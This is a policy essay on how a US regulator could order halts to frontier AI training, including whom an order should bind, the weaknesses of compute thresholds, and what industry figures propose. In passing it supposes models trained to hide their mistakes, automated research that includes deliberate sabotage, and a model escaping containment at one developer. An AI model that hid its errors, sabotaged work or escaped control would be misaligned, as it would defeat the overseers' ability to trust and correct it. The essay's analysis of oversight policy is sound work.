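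A flaw could also come from a shared training method. Suppose four developers reward their models in a way that accidentally teaches the models to hide mistakes. The better precedent is then the brief period in 1979 when the FAA grounded only the DC-10s on which mechanics had removed the engine and pylon together. The regulator would have to find that the method probably caused the flaw, then order every developer using that method to stop. A developer that concealed its method or called it something else might escape the order.

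That narrower order lasted only a few days because inspectors had missed some cracks. An AI regulator should expect similar mistakes and quickly test a few models from developers that do not use the method. If those models also hid their mistakes, the method would not be the whole explanation.

### Automated AI research at several developers

The hardest case would be a halt ordered before anything had gone wrong. Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose three developers are each a few months from models that could do nearly all AI research without people.

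The nearest precedent in transport law, though not a close one, is the flight cuts of November 2025, which also restricted companies that had done nothing wrong. An AI regulator would have to find that nobody could supervise automated research at its expected speed. It could base this finding on tests at several developers, such as measurements of how often human reviewers miss deliberate sabotage. The order should then bind every company able to automate the research.

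A halt on training above 10^26 operations would do less good if a dangerous model already existed, though, because it would not stop anyone from running that model. Running a finished model is called inference, and Barnett notes that such models could rapidly improve AI methods through inference alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore distinguishes restrictions on training, inference and post-training.

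Some estimates suggest how large the difference could be. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modeled several restrictions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. Making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research postponed full automation of that research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

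These figures are very uncertain and come from a group that favors a pause. But there is a plausible reason for the difference, which is that researchers can keep improving their methods during a pretraining delay and then use them in a better run. An emergency order that covered only large training runs could therefore burden developers heavily and gain very little time.

The order could instead restrict how developers use their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They could keep earning money but could not train new frontier models. They might still prepare by generating training data before the order took effect, and their human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The order would not cover foreign developers or US companies whose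 models fell outside the law.

### Halting one developer while its rivals continue

The best reason to name one developer is that evidence about one developer is usually more specific than evidence about a whole industry. Investigators can examine a particular model, its logs and the damage it did, and a judge can decide whether they show a danger. But investigators find the most evidence where an accident has already happened, which may be a poor guide to where the next one will happen.

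Naming one company also costs less in total, but that company bears the whole cost. If developers expect the government to halt only the company that reports an incident, each has a reason to describe its own incidents as minor. An industry-wide halt would weaken this incentive, because a company that reported a problem would not fall behind its rivals. But it would also halt careful developers because of a careless one, so they might see less reason to spend money on safety. Letting developers resume work once they proved their safeguards worked would partly solve this, although the government would then have to judge each company separately.

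How much halting one developer slows AI depends on that developer's lead. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and the government halts A for 135 days, or about four and a half months. B reaches A's level after three months and is about six weeks ahead when A resumes. The order therefore delays the most advanced model by only three months. If A had not been leading, the order would not have delayed the most advanced model at all.

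This matters little if the danger is A's poor security, because stopping A stops the danger. But if the danger is the ability both companies are trying to reach, B could take the lead with worse safeguards. OpenAI likewise argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. In its post *People must remain in control of the future*, it also credits competition with helping prevent a concentration of power. Halting one of only a few leading developers would weaken that competition.

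The same reasoning applies between countries, because a US order against every US developer still leaves foreign developers free to continue. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China in capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American discoveries. The estimate could easily be wrong, because Chinese developers might find their own improvements more quickly once they had nothing left to copy.

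The risk of favoritism is another reason to cover every developer above a threshold. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer could reasonably fear that the government would use a halt to punish criticism. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, warned that the government might act without due process for the company, using legally questionable powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI. It called this a serious problem. A general threshold offers some protection because officials cannot restrict a company they dislike without also restricting others.

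The government could use a computing threshold to target a disfavored company, although the AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on computing rules this out. If company A were training with 3 × 10^26 operations and its rivals with 9 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 would stop only A. The timing of a halt can also favor one company. Congress could reduce the danger of targeting by setting the threshold before an emergency, when nobody knows whom it would affect.

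Even a fair halt would favor whoever was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. That is a good reason to let a regulator with no stake in the outcome decide who must stop, though it does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

### What a compute threshold gets wrong

A compute threshold is predictable and spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the few companies able to train frontier models do so only once or twice a year. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold creates a sharp boundary.

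Better algorithms may quickly allow equally capable models to fall below the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model now takes 10^26 operations, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later at the slow rate and about 1.7 × 10^24 at the fast one. The range is so wide that a regulator could hardly predict the right threshold a year ahead.

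Developers can also substitute other kinds of computing for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing for inference. A model could, for example, try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability normally needing 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning toward its threshold, but not inference.

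At the same time, the threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI, a research group, identified xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025 as the first model in its data with more than 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027. For the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

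According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. If that had continued since February 2025, the largest training runs would now use about 13 times as many operations as Grok-3 did. A halt with a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore stop companies well behind the frontier, including any that had trained a mediocre model inefficiently.

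So the threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others. Raising it would exempt the mediocre model, but it would also exempt more small, dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, and each would take effect at least 180 days after publication. At the rates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 7.5 in 180 days.

Congress could instead set a basic definition and let the regulator broaden or narrow it, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes. In comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI supported using compute thresholds for now, alongside other measures, but stressed that regulators must be able to update the thresholds quickly. For an emergency order, those other measures could include scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

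*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing such limits on a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But a developer can know the number of operations before training begins, and can learn the perplexity only as training proceeds. Later training can also make a model better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

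A regulator would also have to verify whatever number it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that existing thresholds depend on companies' self-reported figures, and that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check them. The FAA can count aircraft in the sky, but a developer could split its training among several data centers and report only some of it.

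Foreign and open models are a problem for any measure. A US order cannot stop a training run in China, however much compute the run uses. If the Chinese developer then publishes the model's parameters, US companies can run the model without training one themselves. The FAA could keep foreign DC-10s out of US airspace, but nobody can reliably keep a one-terabyte file out of the country. A compute threshold would mainly restrict large American developers, which may also be best able to afford good safeguards.

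### What companies and their critics want

Amodei opposes a general pause because he fears authoritarian countries would get ahead, wants AI's benefits to arrive, and believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. In June he had already called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He now supports a power to block releases and risky training, which would follow a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

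Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want limits that apply to every leading developer. In their proposal, companies would agree on how far AI could exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. This deals with the problem of rivals overtaking a cautious company, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they do, the proposal could mean almost anything from a mild slowdown to a halt.

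The AI Futures Project supports the broadest halt. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written soon after a July letter from more than 1,000 AI company employees, its members disagreed about whether to slow development aggressively right away. By December 1, Lifland was calling for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Under his proposal, if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

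The group thinks the government could impose limits now with little preparation. That may be true technically, but without a new statute an industry-wide halt would probably fail in court. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about time. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

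David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He has a point, since OpenAI had paused some of its work and Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

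A company that slows down alone cannot stop its rivals from continuing. Developers could agree to slow down together. A September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urged all of them to negotiate such an agreement and let outsiders verify it. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Airlines also faced this problem during the flight cuts.

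Others object to strict regulation in general. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warned against "heavy-handed" rules and favored a light touch that would address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. An industry-wide halt would be hard to reconcile with that position, though a narrow power to stop a demonstrably dangerous model might be easier to accept. The paper also noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's more limited ideas had already met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

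### Options between one developer and all

An order could cover a model and the versions derived from it instead of a company. This would work well for a flaw in widely used parameters, especially if a few cloud companies ran most of the copies. It would do little about an equally dangerous model that a rival developer had trained independently, or about copies on private computers.

The government could also stop one developer and impose conditions on the rest. After an escape at developer A, for example, it could halt A's training and give every other frontier developer 72 hours to test its containment and report the result. It could then halt training at any company that failed or refused the test. This would apply the lesson of Philadelphia with fairly little disruption, because a developer with good containment could keep training during the test.

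Many developers should already have some of the necessary information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US state and foreign laws and bills repeatedly include the same four requirements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. An emergency order could require companies to update that work for a newly discovered hazard. The results would be much more reliable if outside evaluators already worked inside each company, as Amodei and Lifland both want. Otherwise the regulator would rely on companies to assess themselves, as the FRA did with unattended trains.

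A third possibility is to widen the order as evidence accumulates, as the FAA did with the MD-11. An AI regulator could start with the developer that had the accident, add others that used the same method, and cover everyone only if tests showed that the problem did not depend on the method. Each step would have its own evidence, which would help the regulator defend it in court. Congress would have to authorize the wider steps in advance, because section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a separate finding for each developer's model.

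Widening an order takes time, and the first version may be too narrow, as the first recall of the Galaxy Note 7 was. AI developers not covered by the first order could also use the warning to finish their training runs or copy their models abroad.

If a mistake could be catastrophic, the regulator might do better to halt every developer above the threshold and then release companies quickly. Suppose eight developers each had to stop using 30,000 chips for three days, and each chip-hour costs $3. The idle computing would cost about $52 million in total, or $520 million if each developer had ten times as many chips. That cost is modest if investigators have good reason to suspect a shared and immediate danger, and if three days is enough to find out which developers have it. Halting everyone would not be worth the cost if the investigation took 11 months, as it did for Keystone.
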